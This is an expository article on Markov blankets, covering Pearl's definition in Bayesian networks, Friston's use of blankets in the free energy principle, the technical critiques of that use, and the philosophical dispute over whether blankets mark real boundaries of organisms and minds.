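# Markov blankets: statistical boundaries and their use in thinking about agents

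## What a Markov blanket is in a Bayesian network

In a probabilistic model, a Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the model useless for predicting it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, as part of a theory of how a machine could reason under uncertainty without consulting everything it knows at every step. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to define the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings, and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch and others used it to define the boundary of an agent. Both uses start from Pearl's definition, which is entirely about probabilities.

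### Conditional independence and the burglar alarm

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once you know Z, learning Y tells you nothing more about X. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write the condition as

$$P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

for all values x, y and z where z has a probability above zero. X, Y and Z can each be a single variable or a group. The relation is symmetric: if Y is irrelevant to X given Z, then X is irrelevant to Y given Z.

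Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, illustrate the idea with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A house has an alarm that responds to motion, which a burglar or the neighbour's cat may cause. A surge in the electricity supply can also set the alarm off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has severe tinnitus (a ringing in the ears) and sometimes phones when it is silent.

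That makes eight yes-or-no variables, and a full table of their joint probabilities needs 255 separate numbers. A Bayesian network needs far fewer. It is a graph without loops whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables each one's probability directly depends on. Here arrows run from burglar and cat to motion, from motion and surge to alarm, from alarm to both phone calls, and from tinnitus to John's call. Each variable gets a small table of its own, conditional on its "parents", the nodes with arrows into it. With initials for the variables (e for the surge, m for motion), the probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product:

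$$P(b)\,P(c)\,P(e)\,P(t)\,P(m \mid b,c)\,P(a \mid m,e)\,P(g \mid a)\,P(j \mid a,t)$$

(The formula that Bruineberg and colleagues print omits the factor P(t), presumably by mistake.) The model now needs eighteen numbers instead of 255 because it leaves out some of the possible arrows. For instance, it has no arrow from cat to alarm because it assumes that the cat affects the alarm only by moving.

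In this example the arrows run from cause to effect, but Sheldon warns in *Directed Graphical Models*, a set of lecture slides, that the mathematics does not require this. An arrow can also run from effect to cause or have no causal meaning.

### The definition and the recipe

Let V be all the variables in the model and X one of them. A set B of other variables is a Markov blanket of X if X is conditionally independent of everything else given B:

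$$X \perp V \setminus (B \cup \{X\}) \mid B$$

*Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) applies the same definition to a group of variables in place of X. Friston's later use requires this form. For example, the two phone calls taken together have the blanket {alarm, tinnitus}.

In a Bayesian network, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children (the nodes its arrows lead to), and its children's other parents. Pearl and colleagues derive this rule by generalising an old fact about Markov chains, sequences in which each outcome depends only on the one before it. Given the entire past and future of such a chain, the outcome at any step depends only on its two neighbours. In a network that is a single chain, those two neighbours are the blanket.

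The parents of "motion" are burglar and cat, its only child is the alarm, and the alarm's other parent is the surge, so the blanket is {burglar, cat, alarm, surge}. "John calls" has no children, so its blanket is its parents, {alarm, tinnitus}. If you know whether the alarm sounded and whether John's ears are ringing, nothing about burglars, cats, power surges or Gloria can improve your estimate of whether John will phone.

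The product above shows why the recipe works. When everything except motion (m) is held fixed, the factors that don't contain m are constants and cancel, so the probability of motion depends only on P(m | b,c) and P(a | m,e). Apart from m itself, the variables in these two factors are b, c, a and e.

### Why the children's other parents belong

Motion's blanket includes the surge as well as the burglar, the cat and the alarm. The surge is the least obvious member, because a fluctuation in the grid has no influence on whether anything moves in the house. Some arithmetic shows why it has to be there.

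Ignoring the burglar and the cat, suppose that motion and surge are independent, each with probability 0.1, and that the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them occurs. It stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it sounds with probability 0.19. Motion always triggers it, so the probability of motion given the alarm is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If the electricity company then confirms a surge, the probability of motion falls back to 0.1, because the surge would have set off the alarm anyway. If the company instead rules out a surge, the probability rises to 1. News about the surge would tell us nothing about motion if we didn't know whether the alarm had sounded, but it does once we know that it has. The set {burglar, cat, alarm} on its own is therefore not a blanket for motion.

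A common effect of two causes, like the alarm here, is a collider. Learning its value makes the causes dependent even if they were independent before. This pattern of inference is called "explaining away", and several later arguments about organisms and agents depend on it.

Observing an effect of a collider can make the collider's causes dependent, even if the collider itself is not observed. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *9.3 Belief Networks*, a section of their AI textbook, give an example in which either fire or tampering can set off an alarm, which is the collider. The alarm makes people leave the building, and Sam reports, not very reliably, that they are leaving. Tampering starts with a probability of 0.02. Seeing smoke leaves it at 0.02, because smoke is evidence only about fire. Sam's report raises it to 0.399. If there is also smoke, it drops to 0.028, since a fire now accounts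 for the report, and if there is no smoke, it rises to 0.501.

Pearl and colleagues combine all this into a general test called d-separation, which checks every route between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks any route through it, unless both arrows on that route point into it. Such a variable is called a collider, and it blocks the route until it or one of its descendants is known. If the known variables leave every route blocked, X and Y are conditionally independent given those variables. In the alarm example, knowing the alarm blocks the routes from motion to the two phone calls, but it also opens the route from motion to the surge, and the only way to close that route again is to include the surge among the known variables.

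### Blanket and boundary

A blanket need not be small, because adding variables to a blanket gives another blanket. In the alarm network, John's call has 32 blankets, each consisting of alarm and tinnitus together with any selection from the other five variables. (The count assumes that no combination of values has probability zero.) A blanket from which you can remove nothing is a Markov boundary, and John's call has just one, {alarm, tinnitus}.

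A variable can have more than one boundary. Suppose the alarm has a lamp that lights exactly when the siren sounds. Once you know the state of either the lamp or the siren, learning the other's state adds no information about John, so {siren, tinnitus} and {lamp, tinnitus} are both boundaries. Liu and Liu call such a pair information equivalent. Excluding such pairs amounts to assuming the intersection property: if X is independent of Y given Z and W, and of W given Z and Y, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z alone. When this property holds, every variable has exactly one boundary. It holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability. The lamp violates this condition because it can never be lit while the siren is silent.

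This exception is fragile in one sense. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that adding a little noise to every variable outside one of several boundaries makes that boundary the only one. If the lamp fails once in a thousand times, {siren, tinnitus} becomes the only boundary. But exact or near-exact redundancy is common in some kinds of data. Embeddings, for example, are lists of numbers that machine-learning models use to represent words. According to *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023), the intersection property rarely holds for embeddings when a geometric relation between the lists replaces independence.

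The graphical recipe always gives a blanket, but it may not give the boundary unless the graph is faithful to the distribution, meaning that every independence in the distribution can be read off the graph. A correct graph can be unfaithful if it is badly arranged. If we build the alarm network backwards, starting with the phone calls, we need an arrow from Gloria's call to John's, because each is evidence for the other, and arrows from both calls to the alarm. The recipe then gives {John's call, alarm} as the blanket of Gloria's call, although the alarm alone would be enough. Pearl and colleagues note more generally that a different ordering of the variables may show a smaller set.

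Authors do not use "Markov blanket" and "Markov boundary" consistently. Bruineberg and colleagues trace the distinction to Pearl's 1988 book and report that later textbooks came to use "Markov blanket" for the minimal set. They follow the textbooks, as do *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) and *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026). Liu and Liu keep the terms distinct. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which belongs to Friston's school, has a footnote explaining that it uses them interchangeably. A phrase like "the Markov blanket of X" therefore usually means the boundary, with the unstated assumption that X has only one.

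### What the idea was for

Pearl wanted to know which variables an inference can leave out. Pearl and colleagues write of a "permission to ignore" that lets a reasoning system act on local information. Pearl's *Evidential reasoning using stochastic simulation of causal models* (1987) describes an early practical use, a method that estimates probabilities by generating random scenarios and counting how often an event occurs, using only local computations.

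Gibbs sampling, a standard method today, fixes the observed variables, gives the others arbitrary values, and then repeatedly redraws each of these others at random from its distribution given the current values of all the rest. Only the values in a variable's Markov blanket affect that distribution, so each redraw depends on just a few neighbours. Poole and Mackworth, in *9.7 Stochastic Simulation*, apply the method to their fire alarm example, where the blanket of tampering is {fire, alarm}. If the current scenario has a fire and a silent alarm, tampering gets a weight of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, because tampering is rare but would silence the alarm half the time. No tampering gets 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, because an untouched alarm misses a fire once in a hundred times. The sampler therefore picks tampering with probability 0.505. The smoke, the people leaving and Sam's report do not enter the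 calculation. Each step takes little computation, but the sampler may need many steps. When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, it can stay in one likely scenario for a very long time before it reaches another.

Markov blankets also reduce the computation needed for variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. It measures closeness through variational free energy, which gives Friston's free energy principle its name. In the common "mean-field" version, the algorithm improves its estimate for one group of variables at a time, and each improvement needs averages over only that group's blanket.

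The same reasoning applies to choosing which columns of a data table to use for prediction. If Y is the quantity to predict, the columns outside Y's blanket add no information once you know the ones in it. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025) writes this as P(Y | X) = P(Y | X_MB), where X is all the columns and X_MB those in the blanket. In theory, the boundary is the smallest set of columns that loses no information. In the experiments of *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026), restricting a predictor to the true boundary helped on wide tables with many redundant columns, but how much it helped depended on the amount of data and the prediction method. This is roughly what one should expect, since with unlimited data a good method would learn to ignore the surplus columns.

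### Properties of the definition

A Markov blanket is a feature of a probability distribution. The graph is convenient but not necessary, because, as Bruineberg and colleagues point out, you can get the required independences directly from the distribution. The blanket of John's call consists of a siren in someone else's house and a condition of John's ears, which do not physically surround the call. Motion's blanket includes an event in the electricity grid. A blanket sometimes coincides with a physical surface, but the definition does not require it. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that blankets in this original sense belong to models and do not by themselves mark boundaries in the world.

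Every variable in a Bayesian network has a Markov blanket, so having one does not set a variable apart from the others. The set of all the other variables is trivially a blanket, because it leaves nothing outside to be independent of. If you remove members until removing any more would stop the set from being a blanket, what remains is a Markov boundary, which may be empty if the variable is independent of the rest.

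A variable's Markov blanket depends on which other variables the model includes, even when the physical system stays the same. In the full network, the blanket of John's call is {alarm, tinnitus}. If the alarm is removed, leaving seven variables, motion and surge take its place in the blanket because they are now the best available evidence about whether there was anything to hear. Gloria's call also joins the blanket, provided the alarm is not perfectly reliable, because it can give evidence about whether the alarm sounded that motion and surge do not. Adding a variable for the battery in John's phone would add that variable to the blanket.

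## How Friston uses the blanket to separate a living thing from its surroundings

Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that a living thing keeps itself within a narrow range of states. A human body, for example, spends nearly all its life within a few degrees of 37°C, which makes a temperature of 37°C probable and one of 20°C very improbable. The "surprise" of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so staying alive means keeping surprise low.

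An organism cannot calculate its surprise directly, because the probability of what it senses depends on everything that might be going on outside. Variational free energy is an upper limit on surprise that is easier to calculate. Let y be the state of the outside, b the state of the boundary, and q(y) a guess about the outside in the form of a probability distribution. Then

$$F = -\ln p(b) + D_{KL}\big[q(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid b)\big]$$

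The first term is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the correct conclusion about y given b. It is zero only when the two agree.

For example, suppose a fish's skin is in a state with probability 0.2, and given that state, the surrounding water is 90% likely to be warm. The surprise is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the fish guesses that the water is 50% likely to be warm, this adds a divergence of 0.51, so the free energy is 2.12. Improving the guess to 90% lowers the free energy to 1.61. To lower it further, the fish has to act, such as by swimming somewhere that puts its skin in a more probable state. Friston treats the better guess as perception and the swimming as action, and calls the whole process active inference.

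Friston had argued earlier that a system that failed to minimise free energy would disperse and so could not exist. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he called this argument "somewhat tautological" and reversed it, arguing that any system that persists and has a Markov blanket will appear to minimise free energy and so to infer what is outside it. The blanket determines which variables count as the system and which as its surroundings.

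### Internal, external, sensory and active states

Friston divides the variables into external states y, internal states x, and a blanket between them made of sensory states s and active states a. In a cell, the internal states are those of the cell's interior, the sensory states are those of the membrane, and the active states might be those of the protein filaments that support it. The variables change according to

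$$\begin{aligned}
\dot y &= f_y(y,s,a)+\omega_y & \qquad \dot a &= f_a(s,a,x)+\omega_a\\
\dot s &= f_s(y,s,a)+\omega_s & \qquad \dot x &= f_x(s,a,x)+\omega_x
\end{aligned}$$

where each f is a tendency to change and each ω is random noise. The internal states x do not appear in the left-hand pair of equations, and the external states y do not appear in the right-hand pair. The outside therefore drives the sensory states, the inside drives the active states, and neither side drives the other directly.

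### The primordial soup

Friston argued that such an arrangement is almost inevitable wherever forces are short-range, and offered a simulation of 128 particles as a proof of principle. Each particle, which can be thought of as a large molecule, has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaotic motion. Particles influence one another only within one unit of distance. They repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly when their electrochemical states match. Friction slows them, and a background force pulls them all towards the centre. Friston chose a third of the particles at random and prevented them from influencing the others electrochemically.

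After 2048 simulated seconds, Friston built a matrix A that recorded which particles had affected which at any time in the last 256 seconds. The next step was to find the most densely interconnected cluster, using the principal eigenvector of the matrix

$$B = A + A^T + A^T A$$

whose three terms pick out a particle's children, its parents, and its children's other parents. The eight particles with the highest scores became the internal ones. Friston traced their blanket with the recipe for Bayesian networks, and called its members sensory if external particles influenced them and active if not. That left 82 external particles and 38 in the blanket. In the resulting picture, the eight sit close together with the blanket around them, much like a cell.

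Bruineberg and colleagues point out that much of this result depends on the modeller's choices. Friston fixed the number of internal particles at eight in advance. The matrix records electrochemical influence but not Newtonian forces, so a particle from the silenced third can push its neighbours and still count as having no effect on them. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would give a different matrix. Friston also assumed that the soup had reached a steady state when the simulation stopped. Since only nearby particles interact, those connected to a central clump can be expected to surround it.

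Friston also ran two tests. In the first, electrochemical activity in the internal particles predicted the movements of some external particles. For five of the 82 external particles, the prediction was better than the best result in a control with time reversed. In the second, Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours, and the structure fell apart within 512 seconds. These tests show that the inside and outside are related and that the cluster depends on its interactions. Neither tests whether the inside is independent of the outside given the blanket. Friston relied on the recipe for that, but the recipe is valid for graphs without loops, and particles in the soup influence each other in both directions.

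### What "the inside infers the outside" requires

To describe the inside as inferring the outside, later versions of the argument need at least the following:

- The system has a steady state, meaning a probability distribution over its states that stays the same while the states themselves keep changing.
- In that distribution, inside and outside are independent given the blanket's value at a single moment. This is an instantaneous blanket.
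- A smooth map links the expected internal state to the expected external state. Each value of the blanket comes with an average inside and an average outside. If no two values share the same average inside, then that average identifies a distribution over the outside, which one can call a belief.

Unlike an instantaneous blanket, a path blanket makes inside and outside independent given the blanket's whole history. Two systems with three variables each show that the absence of direct coupling between inside and outside does not guarantee either kind of blanket. In both, y is outside, b is the blanket, x is inside, and each variable receives independent noise of variance 2 per unit time.

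The first is a chain:

$$\dot y=-y+\omega_y,\qquad \dot b=-b+y+\omega_b,\qquad \dot x=-x+b+\omega_x$$

Think of three leaky tanks in which water runs from y to b to x, with levels measured from their averages. In the steady state, the covariance of y and x is 1/4, that of y and b is 1/2, that of b and x is 7/8, and the variance of b is 3/2. The covariance of y and x given b is therefore

$$\frac14-\frac{(1/2)(7/8)}{3/2}=\frac14-\frac{7}{24}=-\frac1{24}$$

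An instantaneous blanket would require the top and bottom tanks to be independent given the middle tank's present level. They aren't, because the bottom tank's level (x) depends on past values of the middle tank's level (b). If the top tank is unusually full, the middle one has probably been rising, so it was probably lower a little while ago and has sent less water down. That information is in the middle tank's full history but not in its present level. Given that history, the top tank's level adds no information about the bottom one, so the path blanket holds.

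The second system is symmetric:

$$\dot y=-2y+b+\omega_y,\qquad \dot b=-2b+y+x+\omega_b,\qquad \dot x=-2x+b+\omega_x$$

These equations could describe three rooms in a row, with temperatures measured relative to the air outdoors. The middle room, b, exchanges heat with both end rooms, x and y, which also lose heat to the outdoors. The covariance of y and x given b is exactly zero, so the instantaneous blanket holds. But the path blanket fails because both end rooms heat the middle room, making the middle room's history a collider. If the middle room warmed while room y was cold, room x was probably warm.

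Splitting the blanket into sensory and active parts removes this collider. Suppose a wall divides the middle room into s, next to y, and a, next to x. The probability of a complete history of all four rooms is then the product of two factors, one for the changes in y and s, which does not involve x, and one for the changes in a and x, which does not involve y. The histories of y and x are therefore independent given the histories of s and a, provided that y and x started out independent given the blanket. The same reasoning applies to any system that obeys Friston's four equations. Such a system need not have an instantaneous blanket, since the tanks lack one and still satisfy the equations with b as a purely sensory state.

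### How common are instantaneous blankets?

Friston claimed in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) that a steady-state blanket implies the restricted pattern of influence, and vice versa. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai proved in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables (external, sensory, active and internal), and every coupling that Friston's equations allow has strength −2/3. A blanket requires the entry linking the internal and external variables in the inverse covariance matrix to be zero, but here it is −12/85.

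Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted the point in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply to an earlier version of the critique. They wrote that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and that early formulations had not made this explicit. This restriction excludes the counterexample but leaves open how many systems meet both conditions.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied that question in linear systems with weak coupling. If there is one variable of each kind and the noise is as above, the entry that must vanish is approximately

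$$H_{yx}\approx-\tfrac14\,(C_{ys}C_{xs}+C_{ya}C_{xa})$$

where C_ys is the strength with which s drives y, and so on. Each product represents a blanket variable that drives both sides and leaves a trace of its past in each. An exact blanket requires these products to be zero or to cancel, and stronger coupling adds further terms that must vanish too. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that blankets appear only for particular combinations of parameters.

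Their result also allows approximate blankets. In the tank example, no variable drives both sides. If both couplings have strength c instead of 1, the covariance of y and x given b is −(c⁴/16)/(1 + c²/2). At c = 0.1 its magnitude is about six millionths, which hardly any experiment would detect.

The motion of these systems can be split into a part that climbs towards more probable states and a "solenoidal" part that circulates among equally probable ones. Friston compares the combination to walking up a winding mountain path. Circulation keeps a system out of thermodynamic equilibrium, which is necessary for life. But to connect the motion to free energy, Friston's 2013 argument also assumes that there is no circulation between the four kinds of state.

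Aguilera and colleagues found that, under weak coupling, this forces all influence between the groups to be symmetric. It also removes the direct effect of sensory states on internal states and of active states on external states. The four groups then form a chain, in the order external, sensory, active, internal, and each directly influences only its neighbours. Biehl and colleagues derived the same chain from slightly different assumptions, and doubted whether "sensory" and "active" were still suitable names.

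Friston and colleagues proposed a looser condition that allows circulation between outside and sensory states, and between active and internal states, but not between these two pairs. An eardrum vibrating with the air would be an example of circulation within the first pair, and a brain circuit that produces the rhythm of breathing would be an example within the second. Aguilera and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this version leads to free energy minimisation.

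Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when a linear system of this looser form has a blanket. The circulating coupling between external and sensory states, multiplied by the statistical coupling between sensory and internal states, must equal zero. They argue that this becomes likely in large systems if both kinds of coupling are local, because both matrices then consist mostly of zeros and multiplying them rarely pairs two non-zero entries. But they acknowledge that locality is an assumption. It is an especially strong assumption for statistical coupling, since it already means that most pairs of variables are conditionally independent.

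*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) reports Dalton Sakthivadivel's proof that blankets exist with probability one in many sufficiently large coupled systems. These blankets are approximate, meaning that the remaining dependence becomes negligible. On this view, the linear examples show only that blankets are rare in small systems.

Evidence from nonlinear systems is less favourable, though these systems are also small. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, measured conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another once a third is known. They found it clearly above zero in a pair of coupled Lorenz systems. They also studied networks of six on-off units. Networks with symmetric couplings were at equilibrium and had exact blankets. Among those with asymmetric couplings,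 networks further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. Heins, a co-author, had made the argument from high dimensions with Da Costa, and the paper with Aguilera describes that argument as "a speculation". Tests on large systems out of equilibrium would help settle the question.

### Does the inside infer anything?

Even a perfect instantaneous blanket does not establish that the inside holds beliefs. Friston argued in 2013 that there is always a guess q(y | x), depending only on the internal state, whose free energy describes how the system moves. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples in which no such guess exists. In other systems the guess exists but can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Friston had inferred that the divergence between the two must be zero because it does not change with the internal and active states, but a quantity can be constant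 without being zero. Friston and colleagues treat the gap as the difference between exact and approximate inference. This defence is weak, because an approximation with no limit on its error need not resemble the right answer.

Newer versions avoid these counterexamples by having the expected internal state, rather than the actual one, encode the belief. In the three rooms, if the middle room is 4 degrees warmer than the outdoors, each end room is expected to be 2 degrees warmer than the outdoors, so the expected temperatures of the inside and outside rooms match. But you can calculate the inside room's expected temperature from the middle room's alone, and once you know the middle room's temperature, the inside room's actual temperature adds no information about the outside room. Biehl and colleagues therefore question whether the inside encodes the belief.

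The map can also exist without a blanket. In the tanks, where the instantaneous blanket fails, the expected y is always 4/7 of the expected x. Aguilera and colleagues show that such maps exist in a broad class of linear systems, with or without blankets.

The main objection from Aguilera and colleagues is that the argument wrongly equates the average rate of change with the rate of change of the average. In the three rooms, the expected value of y given b is b/2, so the average of −2y + b is zero whatever b is. If that average were the rate of change of room y's expected temperature, the expected temperature would never change, but it changes every time b does. Some defenders now say that the inference holds only on average, over many possible histories. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which tells you little about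 what any one animal will do.

### From states to paths

By 2025, some of the principle's supporters had moved from instantaneous blankets to path blankets. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, which mainly presents an algorithm for finding blankets, says that systems without direct coupling do not generally have a steady-state blanket, and defines the blanket over paths instead. It also claims that a path blanket exists even when both sides drive the same blanket variable, but the three rooms are a counterexample. The claim holds if the blanket has separate sensory and active parts, a condition the paper later introduces as a simple special case.

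The path version gives a firmer basis for saying where a system ends, because it follows from what influences what and does not need a steady state. However, it requires knowing the blanket's whole history. Independence between paths also does not provide a map from inside to outside, so the claim about inference still needs a separate argument.

Recent statements of the principle are more cautious than the 2013 paper. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) writes that self-maintaining systems can "under suitable assumptions" be described as if they minimise free energy. De Vries wants to build robots that do so by design. The objections in this exchange apply to the claim that free-energy-minimising agents arise by themselves wherever there is a blanket. They do not affect de Vries's project, and Biehl and colleagues say the same of any work that assumes such an agent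 from the start.

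## Whether a Markov blanket is a physical boundary

Several philosophers used Friston's blanket to try to settle where a mind ends and the world begins. Jakob Hohwy argued in 2017 that an agent has to infer everything beyond its blanket, and that all its perception and thought happen inside. On this view, the blanket seals the mind off from the world, and the agent disappears if the blanket breaks down. In the same year, Andy Clark used blankets to defend the nearly opposite view that minds extend beyond the brain. He argued that an organism has several blankets at once and that they shift over time.

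In 2019 Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues wrote, "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological." They meant that the claims concern what exists, not just how to describe it. A year earlier, Ramstead and other co-authors had listed as possible blankets the surface of a cell, the body's sensory surfaces and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web".

Bruineberg and colleagues, who collected these statements, argue that the mathematics alone cannot support such conclusions. They are less critical of Clark, who says only that finding a blanket indicates "some kind of boundary" in the system.

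### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues give the two uses of the term different names. A Pearl blanket is a set of variables in a model, as Pearl defined it. A Friston blanket is a physical boundary in the world, which a cell would have whether or not anyone modelled it. They compare the difference to the one between contour lines drawn on a map and the actual mountains and rivers.

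Critics find signs of confusion in the way people write about Markov blankets. In Pearl's usage, a set of variables counts as a blanket because certain independences hold. Later authors wrote that a blanket "induces" those independences, as if it were an object that blocks influence. A cell membrane does block influence, but anyone who identifies it with a blanket has to explain which physical quantities the variables stand for and why those are the right ones. Pearl's definition, though useful in statistics, leaves both questions open.

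The journal published the article with 35 commentaries, including one by Friston. He answers "Yes and no" to whether the two blankets are different things. He says they are the same mathematical object, which Pearl applied to networks without loops and Friston to networks that unfold over time. In the latter, for example, the present is a blanket between the past and the future. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but Bruineberg and colleagues were distinguishing what people use blankets for. Friston agrees with their reading of that, and says that the free energy principle uses blankets "to model the actual boundaries of living systems". This makes it hard to accept the defence in Mel Andrews's commentary that researchers are only trying out models, and that their critics mistake modelling moves for claims about nature.

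Alex Kiefer and Hohwy challenge the comparison with maps. Contour lines represent elevation, which is real. In their view, a theory represents the world by sharing its structure, so there is nothing wrong in principle with attributing a pattern of conditional independence to an organism. This seems right, and if it is, the dispute is partly empirical. A surveyor can discover that a contour map is wrong, and Kiefer and Hohwy accept that realism about blankets also depends on how well blankets fit the evidence.

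### Literalism, realism and instrumentalism

Bruineberg and colleagues consider three ways to connect a blanket in a model with a boundary in the world.

A literalist holds that the world is a network of interacting systems, each consisting of smaller networks, and that blankets are parts of this network. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this is a metaphysical assumption that the mathematics could not establish. The philosopher Matteo Colombo thinks a literalist could simply agree. Others have similarly argued that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules.

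Realists hold that blankets belong to models but that some of them represent real boundaries. However, many models fit the same system, and each has its own blankets, so realists need a principled reason to prefer one model. If they have one, it is unclear what the blanket adds. Some realists answer that only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy represent real boundaries. But researchers have also applied that description to the Earth's climate, enzyme reactions and the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates the speed of an engine. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) similarly argue in *A Matter of Time* that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind of statistical description, which does not identify the ones that produce and maintain their own boundaries.

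An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world as a Bayesian network, and treats blankets as a guide to where boundaries might be. Bruineberg and colleagues call this position less problematic but also less interesting. Two commentators think it still has problems. Colombo points out that an instrumentalist has to show that the models are useful, for example by making new predictions, and that their usefulness is disputed. Marco Facchin argues that the method is circular, because nobody can look for a system's blanket without first deciding which variables make up the system. In the soup simulation, for example, Friston had to pick out the eight internal particles before tracing their blanket.

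Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, place the instrumental and realist readings on a continuum. A biologist might first use a blanket as a convenient way to divide up a cell's variables, and then add the processes by which the cell rebuilds its membrane. As the model makes more specific causal claims, it becomes reasonable to take it more literally. They argue that the blanket still contributes to the model because it specifies the part that concerns the boundary.

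This is a realistic picture of how scientists work, but it does not fully answer the objection. In the cell example, evidence about how the membrane rebuilds itself justifies the more realistic reading, and a biologist could gather that evidence without mentioning a Markov blanket.

### The doctor's hammer

Even when everyone accepts the same model, its blankets may be in odd places. Bruineberg and colleagues show this with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, which stretches the thigh muscle. A sensory nerve carries a signal to the spinal cord, where motor neurons make the muscle contract, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose. Their network has seven variables:

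- The doctor's intention affects the hammer, which affects the spinal neurons.
- The patient's intention affects the motor command from the brain, which also affects the spinal neurons.
- The spinal neurons affect the leg's movement, and so does a kick to the leg by somebody else.

Suppose the motor command is the internal state. Its parent is the patient's intention, its child is the activity of the spinal neurons, and that child's other parent is the doctor's hammer. The hammer therefore belongs to the motor command's blanket, for the same reason that the power surge belonged to the blanket of motion in the burglar alarm example. If the spinal neurons have fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a motor command less likely. Friston's scheme even counts the hammer as a sensory state of the patient, because the doctor's intention, an external state, drives it.

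One might hope to solve this by counting more of the patient as internal. Applying the recipe to larger groups of variables gives the following blankets:

| Internal states | Blanket |
|---|---|
| Motor command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| Patient's intention, motor command | Spinal neurons, hammer |
| Patient's intention, motor command, spinal neurons | Hammer, leg movement, other person's kick |
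| Patient's intention, motor command, spinal neurons, leg movement | Hammer, other person's kick |

In the last row, everything that belongs to the patient is internal, and the blanket consists entirely of things that other people do.

Colombo suggests that a realist can accept such results, since an intuition about where a boundary should be is not evidence against an accurate model. This position is consistent, but a realist who takes it can no longer claim that blankets match the boundary between an organism and its surroundings as biologists usually understand it.

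A more natural reply is that the model is too crude, because the hammer never touches the spinal neurons. Suppose we add the tendon and the sensory nerve, so that the hammer affects the tendon, which affects the nerve, which affects the spinal neurons. The nerve then replaces the hammer in the motor command's blanket. But this puts the boundary inside the patient's body, and adding more detail would move it further in. The philosopher Michael Anderson pointed out in 2017 that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate. Counting the tendon and the nerve as internal does not help either, because the hammer is a parent of the tendon and so returns to the blanket.

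### Which model, and which blanket?

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that, as with the burglar alarm, the location of a blanket generally depends on which variables the modeller includes and at what level of detail. Both choices depend on the available data and the purpose of the model. For example, a brain scan that averages over small blocks of tissue cannot reveal a blanket around a single neuron. Modellers also prefer simple models that predict well, which is sensible when the aim is prediction but gives no reason to think that a blanket in the simplest adequate model marks the edge of an organism.

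Friston agrees that no blanket is privileged, but denies that this makes the choice arbitrary, because a system can have many real divisions at many scales. Kiefer and Hohwy similarly argue that there are many patterns of conditional independence, some more interesting than others, and that their number does not make any of them less real. According to another commentary, nobody should expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary, and using extra assumptions to choose one is not arbitrary.

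These replies defend realism but give up the original ambition. If a person has real blankets around each cell, each organ and the whole body, finding a blanket cannot settle whether Hohwy or Clark is right about where the mind ends. Kiefer and Hohwy come close to conceding this. They write that we can tell organisms from their environments well enough without the free energy principle, and that the principle is interesting because it explains how systems maintain their boundaries, however we first identify them.

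Facchin adds that blankets are unsuited to that debate. If "internal" means "inside the blanket", and the blanket is defined to enclose everything that makes up the mind, then the mind is internal by definition. But whether a device outside the skull could perform the function of a brain process is at least partly a question of fact.

For Inês Hipólito and Thomas van Es, the research question should decide between blankets. The relevant system for explaining how a baseball outfielder catches a ball is the player, the ball and the field, but explaining the outfielder's play in the game also requires the other players and the score. Lincoln Colling looks instead for physical mechanisms. Two pendulum clocks side by side on a wall can fall into step, while clocks on opposite walls do not. The equations for synchronised motion describe the first pair well, but they apply because the wall carries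 vibrations from one clock to the other. Colling asks for a comparable reason to place a blanket at the brain, the skin or anywhere else.

### The "Markov blanket trick"

Vicente Raja and colleagues made a related objection in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). Once a modeller has drawn a blanket around part of a system, they can describe whatever that part does as inference about the rest, so the description may reflect the modeller's method more than the system.

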